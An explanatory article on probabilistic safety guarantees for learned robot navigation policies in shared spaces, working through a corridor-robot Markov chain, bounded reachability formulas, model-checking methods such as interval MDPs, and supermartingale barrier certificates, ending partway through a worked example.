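# Probabilistic safety guarantees for learned robot policies operating in shared spaces

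## What a probabilistic safety guarantee says

A probabilistic safety guarantee for a robot is an upper bound on the probability that the robot causes a stated kind of harm within a stated time. One example is "at most a 1% chance of hitting someone in the next ten seconds." Engineers want such bounds for robots in shared spaces, such as hospital corridors, where robots and people move at the same time with no fence between them. They can seldom guarantee that no collisions will happen there, because people step out of doorways, sensors measure distances inaccurately and wheels slip. According to *EigenSafe* (2025), which proposes a way to learn such probabilities, it is unrealistic to divide situations strictly into safe and unsafe when chance plays a part, and engineers should measure the probability of no failure over a given period instead.

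### Learned policies and the closed loop

A *policy* is the rule that turns what a robot observes into its next action. Engineers can write this rule by hand. A *learned policy* is usually a neural network, a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, which a training program sets from recorded demonstrations or by trial and error in simulation. The navigation policies in *FlashNav* (2026), for four robot configurations, trained in an average of 30 to 50 seconds on a graphics card, then steered real robots around furniture and pedestrians who stepped into their way. Vision-language-action models are much larger single networks that take in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and output movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that chatbot content filters don't help once an industrial robot has violated a safety zone, because the movement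 has already happened.

An inspector learns almost nothing from reading a learned policy's code, which is a loop of simple arithmetic and can be identical for a good policy and a dangerous one. The policies differ in their weights, and normally no particular weight represents a rule such as "slow down at doors". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons for distrust: these networks perform poorly in conditions unlike those of their training, and deliberately altered inputs can make them produce wrong outputs.

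The network's own scores are a poor substitute for inspection. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested whether signals drawn from the outputs of navigation policies could predict collisions. It measured each signal by the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen risky decision above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. At positions where the robot had not yet stalled, the policy signals ranged from 0.478 to 0.645, while depth readings, which measure the distance to surrounding surfaces, ranged from 0.714 to 0.851.

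Software can prove some facts about a network in isolation, such as that it always outputs a turn command when an obstacle is directly ahead. Such a fact concerns a single run of the network. A moving robot runs its network repeatedly, and each output affects the next input because the robot moves, the people around it respond, and the sensors register a different scene. Engineers call this the *closed loop*, and safety is a property of the whole loop.

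One example is ACAS Xu, a system that gives turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. An early prototype replaced its very large lookup table with 45 small neural networks. Most research on those networks checked input-output facts like the one about the obstacle dead ahead. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, added the flight of the two aircraft to the analysis. Even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed, their search usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's line of flight when the networks' advisory turned it back into the intruder's path. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) had already concluded more generally that verification has to include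 the system's dynamics.

For a robot on the ground, safety also depends on how pedestrians behave. *TASC* (2026) simulated a service robot with a learned policy moving through a crowd of ten, and about one episode in six ended in a collision with a pedestrian. In most of these collisions, the pedestrian walked into a robot they had seen. Halting the robot whenever the predicted time to a collision fell below two seconds raised the collision rate to 30.9%, because pedestrians walked into the stationary robot. The rate also depended on how readily the simulated pedestrians gave way, which is not a property of the network.

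### The corridor robot as a Markov chain

Consider a delivery robot that drives up and down a corridor where people walk. Its *state* is everything about the robot and its surroundings that bears on what happens next. A realistic state would include positions, speeds and headings, but a toy version needs only three: *clear* (nobody close by), *near* (a person close by) and *collision*. Time advances in steps of half a second, and at each step the robot passes from its present state to the next with these probabilities:

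| Present state | Next: clear | Next: near | Next: collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Near | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Collision | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On average, of every 100 steps that begin near a person, 89 end with the corridor clear, 10 with someone still close by and 1 with a collision. The bottom row keeps the model in the collision state after a collision, so that the event remains on record. The *unsafe set* is the set of states that the robot must not enter, which here contains only the collision state.

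This kind of model is a *Markov chain*, meaning the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. So in the table, someone who has stood beside the robot for three seconds faces the same 1% risk in the next half second as someone who has just come round the corner. If the two risks differ in the real corridor, the modeller has to split "near" into finer states, for instance by how fast the person is approaching.

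A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, adds decisions to the table. In each state several actions are available, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a small grid that can head east or southeast from one of the squares. If it heads east, it reaches the square to the east with probability 0.6 and stays where it was with probability 0.4. Formally, an MDP consists of a set of states, including a start state, a set of actions, a function that assigns a probability distribution over next states to each available pair of state and action, and labels such as "hazard" that mark the states of interest.

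Fixing a policy settles the choices in an MDP and leaves only chance, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, which *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) calls the induced chain. The corridor table is such a chain, and it describes the robot under one particular policy, among one particular set of people. Retraining the policy to brake earlier will probably change the row for "near", even though the corridor is the same.

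### The bounded safety property

The requirement for the corridor robot is that, starting from clear, it reaches the collision state within 20 steps with probability at most 1%. Twenty steps of half a second make ten seconds. This stretch of time is the *horizon* of the guarantee, and a single such stretch is a *window*. In symbols the requirement is

P≤0.01 [F≤20 collision]

and the general form is P≤ε [F≤N collision], where N is the horizon in steps and ε, the *failure bound*, is the largest probability of an unsafe event that the guarantee allows. F stands for "eventually" (or "future"), so F≤20 collision is true of a run that enters the collision state at some point in its first 20 steps. P≤0.01 then limits the probability of all such runs taken together. The notation comes from probabilistic computation tree logic, PCTL, a formal language for statements about chance and time.

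Computer scientists began developing the methods behind this notation in the 1980s, mainly to check algorithms that make random choices. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes how the methods were later applied to airbags, pacemakers and mobile robots, including robots that work among people. It also lists machine-learned components among the challenges that verification now faces.

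Any useful bound for this robot must have a step limit. The corridor chain keeps returning to "near", and each step spent there has a 1% chance of collision, so over an unlimited time the probability of a collision is exactly 1. The same would be true if the 0.01 in the table were a millionth.

The starting state matters just as much. A robot that starts near a person has a 1% chance of collision on the first step, which uses up the whole allowance with 19 steps left. The requirement therefore fails from "near" without further calculation. Checking it from "clear" requires repeated multiplication of the table's entries. PRISM, a widely used program for checking such models, treats a bound as true for a model with several starting states only if it holds from every one of them. For an MDP, which leaves decisions open, the bound must also hold under all possible policies, according to *The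 P operator*, a page of PRISM's manual. A developer who wants to know about one learned policy therefore has to fix that policy before checking the formula.

### Three different probabilities

"99% safe" can refer to chance in three different places, and bounds on them are not interchangeable.

The corridor table describes chance *within one run*. If the same robot repeatedly drove the same ten-second run in the same corridor, with the usual flow of people, the sensor noise and the timing of people opening doors would differ each time. The failure bound of 0.01 means that at most 1% of these repetitions would end in a collision.

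Chance *over people and places* enters when the robot works in more than one setting. Suppose a hospital has ten corridors and the robot spends equal time in each. The probability of a collision per window is 0.5% in nine of them and 5.5% in the tenth, which is narrow, so the average is 1%. A guarantee that the average is at most 1% holds, but people who work along the narrow corridor face more than five times that risk. A guarantee of at most 1% in each corridor would fail. The average also depends on how often each setting occurs. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) uses the term "safe operating region" for a set of scenarios in which a policy keeps to its safety constraints over a finite horizon, and gives every scenario in the region equal weight. In a hospital at visiting time, some scenarios occur more often than others,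 so a figure computed under equal weights can be wrong there even if the robot behaves in each scenario just as it did when the figure was computed.

Chance *over the test data* arises because the true transition probabilities are unknown. Testers have to estimate them, or the collision rate itself, from a limited number of trials, which may happen to go well. In *FlashNav*, each robot reached its goal in all five trials in a scene without moving people. A robot that fails one trial in ten would pass such a test 59% of the time, since 0.9⁵ is about 0.59. A bound based on data therefore comes with a *confidence*, written 1 − δ, which is the probability, over the drawing of the test data, that the procedure yields a correct bound. If many teams each ran the test independently and computed a 95% bound, on average at least 95% of them would get a correct one. Bounds with small ε require many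 trials.

The main theorem of *From Global to Local* (2026) separates the probability of an error from the confidence in that bound. For states drawn from a stated sampling distribution, the probability of classifying an unsafe state as safe is at most ε, with confidence at least 1 − β. More data can raise the confidence from 95% to 99.9%, but the robot, and therefore the risk to people, stays the same. Notation varies between papers, which causes mistakes. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), δ is the confidence itself, so a larger δ is better, and the randomness it refers to comes from the verification program's own random choices. A second number, ρ, is an upper bound on the share of certified inputs that are actually unsafe. Converting that share into a probability of collision requires working out how often the robot meets those situations.

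### From ten seconds to a working day

A robot can satisfy a limit of 1% collision probability per ten-second window and still be practically certain to hit someone during an eight-hour shift. The shift contains 2,880 windows. If each carries exactly the permitted 1% and the windows are independent, the probability of finishing the shift without a collision is 0.99²⁸⁸⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

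Limiting the probability of a collision to 1% for the whole shift allows each of the 2,880 windows a probability of about 3.5 in a million (0.01 / 2,880). Even 1% per shift may be too lax for a large operator. A hundred robots that each work 250 shifts a year complete 25,000 shifts, and at 1% per shift about 250 of those would include a collision.

There are two ways to get from a per-window bound to a per-shift bound. The first is to add the bounds for all the windows. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, however the events depend on one another. But the sum can be too high to be useful. For 2,880 windows at 1% it is 28.8, and a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The second is to assume the windows are independent and multiply their probabilities of being safe, as in the calculation with 0.99²⁸⁸⁰.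 The result never exceeds 1, but it is correct only if the windows are independent. For a target of 1% per shift, the two methods give nearly the same limit, since adding allows 3.47 in a million per window and multiplying allows 3.49.

At higher risks, assuming that windows are independent can make a large difference. A robot might start work with a blinded sensor on one day in a hundred and hit somebody in every window that day, but never hit anyone on other days. Each window then has a 1% collision probability, and so does the whole shift, but the independence formula gives almost 100% for the shift. The formula can also underestimate the risk. If exactly one trolley rolls out of a lift in every hundred windows, at a random moment, and the robot always runs into it, each window again has a 1% collision probability. A collision somewhere in the hundred windows is certain, but the formula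 gives only 63%.

Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, measured how far off both methods can be when the points are close together. They simulated robots following a planned path past obstacles and combined the collision probabilities at points along it. In one planar example, the true probability for the whole path was about 1%, but adding gave about 23% and multiplying about 20%. Both methods count the same danger many times, because a robot that has drifted towards a wall at one point is still close to it at the next. As the points get closer together, the sum in their setting grows without limit and the product formula tends to 1, whatever the true risk. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) makes the same objection to the independence assumption. Janson and colleagues point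 out that only adding is sure not to underestimate the risk when it combines the points.

The multiplied figure, (1 − ε)ⁿ, is a valid lower bound on the probability of n safe windows in a row if the bound of ε holds for each window *whatever has happened before it*. The windows need not be independent. The corridor requirement does not meet this condition because it covers only windows that start with the corridor clear. The windows of a shift run back to back, and roughly one in twenty starts with a person already near the robot, where the 1% limit fails. A bound for the shift therefore needs a bound for those windows too.

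### The parts of a complete guarantee

Seven items have to be on the page before anybody can check a guarantee or compare it with another.

| Part | For the corridor robot |
|---|---|
| Property | The robot does not enter the collision state |
| Horizon | 20 steps of half a second |
| Starting states | Clear only |
| Failure bound ε | 0.01 |
| Confidence 1 − δ | None needed while the transition probabilities are simply given; a stated percentage once they come from trials |
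| Operating conditions | This corridor, with stated limits on the robot's speed and on the number of people |
| Modelling assumptions | Three states are enough; the next state depends only on the present one; the probabilities stay the same all day |

The one-line property needs a careful definition. "Collision" might include a light brush against a sleeve, or a person walking into a parked robot, and the *TASC* simulations show how much it can matter whether the second case counts.

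Bak and Tran set a good example for writing down the other parts, although their guarantee is yes-or-no and has no ε. An encounter starts with the two aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. It is unsafe if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. The operating conditions are speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the protected aircraft and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. Bak and Tran give their assumptions about sensors, pilots and intruders in a numbered list, along with the simplification that the analysis checks for collisions only once a second.

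Their results also give a reason to include operating conditions in the safety claim. The system was not safe across the full range of speeds. When they restricted the protected aircraft to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they obtained a proof of safety after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. They found a collision at 964.1 feet per second, just below that range. The proof covers a version of the system that rounds positions, speeds and headings before the networks run, so the guarantee also depends on that rounding.

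Random testing did little to show where the limit lay. In encounters where the vertical gap was closing, there were on average 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million simulations, and 150 million such simulations produced no collisions with the protected aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second. The collision at 964.1 feet per second occurred in this same type of encounter. The failure rate over the whole range of conditions could be very low even though a collision was certain from particular starting points, so anyone who relies on an average needs to know which starting points it includes.

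## Computing the collision probability from a model

Probabilistic model checking is a method for calculating how likely a modelled system is to reach a given state. The user supplies a model, such as a Markov chain, and a formula, such as P≤0.01 [F≤20 collision]. A program called a model checker then works out the probability from the model's transition table, without simulating any runs. Researchers who check learned policies mostly use PRISM or Storm, a similar program.

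The corridor table is ready for this calculation. For a trained network, the user first has to build the induced chain.

### The recursion on the corridor example

Write xₖ(s) for the probability that the robot collides within k steps if it starts in state s. Three rules determine all of these numbers:

- xₖ(collision) = 1 for every k, because the collision has already happened.
- x₀(s) = 0 for every other state, because no steps remain.
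- In all other cases xₖ(s) is the sum, over every possible next state s′, of P(s, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′), where P(s, s′) is the table's probability of moving from s to s′.

The calculation works backwards. It begins with no steps left and adds one step at a time. With c for "clear" and n for "near", the corridor table gives

cₖ = 0.95 cₖ₋₁ + 0.05 nₖ₋₁

nₖ = 0.01 + 0.89 cₖ₋₁ + 0.10 nₖ₋₁

With one step left, a robot in "clear" can't collide and a robot in "near" collides with probability 0.01. With two steps left, the robot in "clear" has a 0.05 chance of moving to "near" and then a 0.01 chance of colliding, which makes 0.0005. Continuing in this way gives:

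| Steps | From clear | From near |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.0110 |
| 5 | 0.0021 | 0.0126 |
| 10 | 0.0047 | 0.0152 |
| 20 | 0.0099 | 0.0204 |
| 21 | 0.0105 | 0.0209 |

The policy narrowly meets the 1% requirement from "clear", with a collision probability of 0.0099, but fails it from "near", where the probability is about twice the limit. It would also fail from "clear" if there were one more half-second step, or if the collision probability in the "near" row rose from 0.0100 to 0.0101.

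The recursion updates two numbers at each of the 20 steps instead of listing the more than one million possible sequences of "clear" and "near". It can also cover an eight-hour shift of 57,600 steps without assuming anything about how ten-second windows depend on one another. Under this model, the robot's chance of finishing the shift without a collision is about 7 in 100 trillion.

### Building the chain from a trained network

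In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker build the chain from the network's outputs. Their program runs the network on the starting state and records every action to which it gives a probability above zero. It looks up the states those actions lead to, runs the network on the new ones, and repeats until no new states appear. Storm then checks the resulting chain.

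In their small example, the policy in position A chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. Going up leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with 0.8, and going down leads to C with 0.4 and to D with 0.6. The chain therefore moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, to C with 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52, and to D with 0.42.

The number of states matters far more than the size of the network, since the program only needs the network's outputs. In a grid world with one agent and two moving obstacles, Gross and Spieker found that the trained policy collided within 100 steps with probability 0.84. The chain had 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions, and the analysis took about 22 minutes, nearly all of it spent building the chain. The state count equals 5⁶, the number of ways to place three objects on a five-by-five grid. On such a grid, each further obstacle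 would multiply the count by 25.

With the policy left out, the model checker considered every possible policy and computed a collision probability of 1. This means only that at least one policy would certainly cause a collision.

Some policies choose at random between actions. Assuming that such a policy always takes its most probable action makes the calculation faster but can underestimate the collision probability. In their results for a climbing game with falling objects, this assumption gave a collision probability of 0 with no limit on the number of steps, while the full calculation gave 1 because the policy's less probable actions eventually made a collision certain.

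The method requires a finite list of states and a policy whose actions depend only on the current state. A delivery robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so no program can query the network at every state.

### Continuous states

The usual approach is to group the states into regions and prove something about each region as a whole. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for neural controllers with an algorithm called MOSAIC. Each region is a box, defined by a range for every state variable. For a robot, one box might contain all situations in which a person is 1 to 2 metres away and approaching at 0.5 to 1 metre per second.

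To find out which action the network takes in each box, the algorithm passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a neuron computes 2x − y, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0.5 and 1, its result must lie between 1 and 3.5. The final ranges may be wider than the true ones, but they include every value the network can produce.

MOSAIC adds a final layer to the network whose output is negative if the network chooses a particular action, say "brake", and positive if it chooses another. Three outcomes are possible for a box:

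- The upper bound on this output is below zero, so the network brakes everywhere in the box.
- The lower bound is above zero, so it brakes nowhere in the box.
- The range includes zero, so the algorithm cuts the box in half along its longest side and tries again.

Once the action is known, the algorithm applies the equations of motion to the whole box to get a new box containing every state the system could reach. It repeats this up to the chosen horizon.

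The result is an MDP, although the policy is fixed. The choices in it no longer stand for decisions by the robot. They stand for the missing information about where in a region the true state lies. To be safe, the model checker assumes the worst and replaces the sum in the recursion by the largest sum that any choice gives:

xₖ(s) = maxⱼ Σ P(s, j, s′) · xₖ₋₁(s′)

Here j runs over the parts of region s in which the system behaves differently. Bacci and Parker proved that this value is never lower than the true failure probability from any state in the region.

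The corridor example shows how the worst-case assumption can loosen the bound. Suppose "near" means closer than two metres, and the network slows the robot down only when the person is closer than one metre. The collision probability per step is 0.5% in the inner half of the region, where the robot is slow, and 1.5% in the outer half. A nearby person is equally likely to be in either half at each step, so the average is the 1% in the table. An MDP that treats "near" as one region with two choices uses 1.5% at every step. Its bound from "clear" over 20 steps is 0.0149, which exceeds the limit, although the true probability is still 0.0099. The modeller can bring the bound back to 0.0099 by *refinement*, which here means splitting "near" into two states and entering how often a person is in each.

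Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum, which has two state variables, and on a cart that balances a pole, which has four. The networks had three layers of 64 neurons. The motion was known exactly, and the only randomness was a fault that made the controller carry out an action twice with probability 0.2. Over a horizon of 7 steps, the pendulum's MDP grew to about 160,000 states, and to about 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement. The cart's MDP had up to about 75,000 states. The runs took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the upper bound on the failure probability was zero, so no failure was possible from there within 7 steps.

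### Interval MDPs for randomised policies

MOSAIC handles networks that pick one action in each state. A randomised policy instead gives each action a probability that varies within a region. Dividing the region into smaller boxes never makes these probabilities exactly constant within each box.

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used an *interval MDP*, in which each transition has a lowest and a highest possible probability. They obtained these limits by bounding the scores from which the network computes its action probabilities. Suppose that throughout a region the score for "brake" lies between 1.0 and 1.5 and the score for "continue" between 0 and 0.5. The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, which divides e^score for one action by the sum of e^score over all actions. The probability of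 "continue" therefore ranges from 0.18, when its score is 0 and the score for "brake" is 1.5, to 0.38, when its score is 0.5 and the score for "brake" is 1.0.

The model checker then runs the recursion with the values in each interval that make failure most likely, while keeping the sum of the probabilities in each row at 1. The result is again an upper bound.

If the interval for an action is too wide, the program splits the region. It samples 1,000 points to see how much the action probabilities vary, then cuts where this best separates high values from low ones. It stops when every action's *spread*, the difference between its highest and lowest probability, is below a set threshold. The program can also merge a new region into an older one that contains it, which saves time but discards information.

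One of the three test problems was a car following another car that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The policy speeds up or slows down, and failure means that it fails to stay behind the car in front. These are some of the results for a horizon of 7 steps:

| Shape of regions | Allowed spread | Merging | States | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
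| Rectangles | 0.5 | No | 8,395 | 0.17 | 64 |
| Rectangles | 0.33 | No | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 3,063 | 0.12 | 30 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | No | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |

The policy, the cars and the starting conditions are the same in every row, but the upper bound ranges from 3.1% to 62%, depending only on how the program divided up the states. All five bounds are valid, so the true failure probability is at most 3.1%. A developer who needed to show that it was at most 1% would have failed with every setting, and could not have told from these figures whether the policy or the analysis was at fault.

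### Why the bounds loosen with time

The 2022 method typically reached at most about 7 steps on the car problem within its three-hour limit. It reached 6 steps on the pendulum, with a bound of 0.057. It reached 20 steps only on a bouncing ball, which has two state variables and simple motion. With the corridor robot's half-second steps, 7 steps would cover 3.5 seconds.

Part of the difficulty is that errors accumulate. Suppose a person starts between 2.0 and 2.5 metres from the robot and comes exactly 0.6 metres closer at every step. After three steps the person is at least 0.2 metres away, so there is no collision. Now suppose the analysis uses a fixed grid of half-metre cells:

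- After one step the distance lies between 1.4 and 1.9 metres. This range touches two cells, so the analysis records only that the distance is between 1.0 and 2.0.
- After the second step it is between 0.4 and 1.4, which the analysis widens to between 0 and 1.5.
- After the third step the range runs from below zero to 0.9, and the analysis reports a possible collision.

The true collision probability is 0, but the upper bound is 1. Reducing the cell size to an eighth of a metre removes this false alarm, because the smallest distance the analysis then allows after three steps is 0.15 metres. However, this quadruples the number of cells for one variable. If every variable needs the same refinement, the total number of cells grows by a factor of 256 for four variables and 65,536 for eight.

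Bacci and Parker's methods avoid some of this widening by drawing new regions as they go instead of using a fixed grid. Their regions still have straight sides, so when the set of reachable states is curved or tilted, the region around it includes states that the system can't reach. Later steps then treat those states as reachable. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes how methods that track reachable states without probabilities also become more pessimistic as the horizon grows.

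The number of variables is the larger obstacle in a shared space. A robot moving on a floor has at least four variables (two for position, one for heading and one for speed), and a person walking past adds about four more. Dividing the range of each variable into ten cells gives 100 million regions, and adding a second person raises the number to a trillion.

Changing how the policy is trained can relieve some of this. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide the state space into cells before training. Their network receives the cell as its input instead of the exact state, so running it once gives the action probabilities for every state in the cell. The verification program can also reuse cells it has already analysed. They report tighter upper bounds over longer horizons than the best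 earlier method. Only developers who train their policy this way from the start can benefit. The policy must also use the same action probabilities throughout a cell, which could be a handicap close to a person, where a few centimetres matter.

### The largest systems in 2025 and 2026

Recent progress has come mostly from better models of uncertainty, tested on controllers that are not neural networks. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, showed why interval MDPs are often loose. An analyst who knows the distribution of the random disturbance can divide it into slices and work out where each slice may send the system. An interval MDP stores only a lowest and a highest probability for each destination region, so it loses track of which slices they came from. In one example with five equally likely slices, one slice always sends the system to either of two regions. The probability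 of landing in one of those two regions is therefore at least a fifth, but the intervals allow it to be zero.

Their alternative, a *set-valued MDP*, keeps the slices. It assigns each slice's known probability to a set of regions and assumes the worst case only for the choice of region within that set. Gracia and Lahijanian proved that the resulting bounds are at least as tight as those of an interval MDP with the same regions and slices.

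They checked a fixed controller that regulates room temperatures over 15 steps:

| Rooms | Regions | Average gap, interval MDP | Average gap, set-valued MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 145 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 1,729 | 0.066 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.021 |

The gap is the difference between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of staying safe. Set-valued MDPs make the gap grow much more slowly, but each extra room still multiplies the number of regions by about twelve.

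A simple wheeled robot with strong random disturbances was much harder. Its state has two position variables and one heading variable, and its task was to reach a goal without entering forbidden areas. With 27,001 regions and a coarse division of the disturbance, the interval MDP gave lower and upper bounds on the probability of success that averaged 0.048 and 0.976 over 100 starting regions. Simulation gave 0.866. The set-valued MDP raised the lower bound to 0.411, and a finer division of the disturbance raised it to 0.707.

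*Unraveling tensor structures in correct-by-design controller synthesis* (2025) handles much larger problems, with up to nine variables and 10²⁷ grid cells. The method represents a huge table through combinations of small ones. In the test system, each variable has its own control input and its own noise, and none influences the others. A robot and a pedestrian who avoid each other do influence each other, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would scale in a shared corridor.

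There is less work on neural policies. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026), which applies PRISM to networks that generate sequences, still cites MOSAIC and the work of Gross and colleagues as the closely related research on neural controllers. Marzari and colleagues report that no standard benchmarks exist for checking policies over many steps, and that attention-based networks, which most vision-language-action models use, remain an open problem.

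Policies with memory add another difficulty, because many networks carry an internal summary of what they have seen, which becomes part of the state. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), range-based methods include summaries that no real sequence of events could produce. The paper proposes learning which summaries can occur and estimating the probability of unsafe actions by sampling, which gives a statistical estimate instead of a bound proved from a model.

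### When the model itself is uncertain

Every calculation so far assumes that the model is correct. This is reasonable for a pendulum, whose motion follows from known physics, but nobody has equally accurate equations for how hospital visitors move. Marzari and colleagues observe that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics. Both of Bacci and Parker's methods also assume that the network receives the true state, whereas a delivery robot receives camera images or laser readings. If the transition probabilities are wrong, the recursion gives a precise collision probability for the model that may not hold in the real corridor.

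The table of transition probabilities can be estimated from observed runs. Dong, Zhao and Huang (2022), in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, did this for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a laser scanner and a learned navigation policy. The states of their Markov chain are risk levels based on the distance to the nearest obstacle: more than three metres, two to three metres, one to two metres and so on, down to a crash. They counted how often the robot moved from each level to each other level, divided by the total moves from that level, and gave the resulting chain to the model checker PRISM.

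The chain is tiny regardless of the network's size, and it needs no equations of motion. But it only estimates the collision probability, without guaranteeing an upper bound. An obstacle 1.5 metres away counts as the same state whether it is approaching or moving away, although the danger differs. Dong and colleagues used 300 runs because their results had stabilised by then, and they did not calculate confidence intervals.

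Interval MDPs are a stronger response. The modeller enters a range for each uncertain probability, and the model checker finds the worst case. Suppose that in the corridor, the probability of moving from "clear" to "near" is known only to be between 0.03 and 0.07, and the probability of moving from "near" to "collision" between 0.005 and 0.015. The probability of staying in "near" remains 0.10, and the probability of being "clear" next makes up the rest of each row. Over 20 steps from "clear", the collision probability is then between 0.0030 and 0.0204. The upper bound has doubled, and because the range includes 1%, the 1% requirement is neither proved nor refuted.

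The upper bound stays valid even if the probabilities change from step to step or depend on what happened earlier, as long as they stay within these ranges. For example, someone who has stood beside the robot for three seconds may have a 0.5% risk of collision in the next half second, and a new arrival 1.5%. The bound covers both without separate states for them. Intervals therefore partly answer the objection that people don't behave like a Markov chain. However, the calculation assigns everyone the new arrival's risk, which overstates the risk to people who have stood there longer.

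The ranges need evidence. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) constructs them from sampled data so that they are correct with a stated probability, which means the final bound must come with a confidence level. When the equations of motion are nonlinear and unknown, the method requires a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how sharply the system's next state can change when its present state changes slightly. Engineers can often derive this constant for a motor, but it is hard to see how they would justify one for a pedestrian, who may change direction suddenly.

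The prospects are better for sensor noise, because engineers can measure it. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for computing a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe when its input follows a known distribution. The range covers a single run of the network. An interval MDP could use such ranges for the policy's behaviour, but it would still need ranges for how people move.

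Wider ranges can't make up for a state the modeller left out. If a laser scanner sometimes fails to detect a glass door or a dark coat, the robot can be beside a person while its software classifies the corridor as clear. In the three-state table, the entry from "clear" to "collision" is exactly zero, and putting ranges around the other entries doesn't change that. The bound will be too low until somebody adds the undetected person to the model.

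## Proving a bound with a certificate function

A *certificate* is a function used to prove a bound on the failure probability. It gives every state a number that works like a danger score. The score must be low wherever the robot may start and high throughout the unsafe set, and its average after the next step must not exceed its current value. The robot can still collide, but only if chance raises the score from low to high, and probability theory limits how often this happens.

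Each condition concerns one state and at most one step. A developer who has checked them all does not need to build a transition table or follow the robot through 20 steps.

### Supermartingales

A *supermartingale* is a sequence of random numbers in which, whatever has happened so far, the expected next number is no greater than the present one. A gambler's money is an example if every game is either fair or favours the casino. Suppose a gambler who can't borrow starts with £1 and goes home on reaching £100. If this happens with probability p, the gambler's final money averages at least 100p, because no other outcome leaves less than zero. The average can't exceed the initial £1, so p is at most 1%. The same argument works for any supermartingale that never goes below zero. If it starts at X₀, then for any positive number λ

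P(the sequence ever reaches λ) ≤ X₀ / λ

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, used this inequality to certify learned policies. Let ρ be the required probability of staying safe. The certificate V must meet four conditions:

- V is at least 0 in every state.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
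- Wherever V is below 1/(1 − ρ), its expected value after one step is no greater than its present value.

For ρ = 0.99, every unsafe state must have a value of at least 100. During a run, V then behaves like the gambler's money, starting at 1 or less, and the robot can't collide unless V reaches 100. Setting λ = 1/(1 − ρ) in the inequality gives a collision probability of at most 1 − ρ, or 1%.

This bound has no time limit, so no certificate of this kind can exist for the corridor robot, which is certain to collide eventually. The bound suits a robot that drives to a charging bay and stays there. For such tasks, Žikelić and colleagues require the certificate's expected value to fall by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the target region. This condition also proves that, with probability at least ρ, the robot reaches the target without entering the unsafe set first.

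### A limited number of steps

With a finite horizon, the average may rise slightly at each step. Let V be at most γ in the starting states and at least 1 in the unsafe set, and let its expected value rise by no more than c per step. The probability of failure within N steps is then at most

γ + cN

The proof adds to the certificate V the average rise still allowed over the remaining steps, so the total after k steps is V + c(N − k). In the next step, V rises by at most c on average and the second term falls by c, so the total is a supermartingale. It starts at no more than γ + cN and is at least 1 when the robot enters the unsafe set. The gambler's inequality with λ = 1 then gives the bound.

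Engineers call such functions *barrier certificates*. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Polynomial Time-Delayed Systems* (2026) traces the finite-horizon bound to work by Kushner in 1967 and by Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas in 2004.

Consider a slightly more careful policy for the corridor robot, which lowers the collision probability beside a person from 1% to 0.75% per step and raises the probability of "clear" next to 89.25%. Give "clear" the value 0.002, "near" 0.010 and "collision" 1. The averages after one step are:

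- from clear, 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 × 0.010 = 0.0024, a rise of 0.0004
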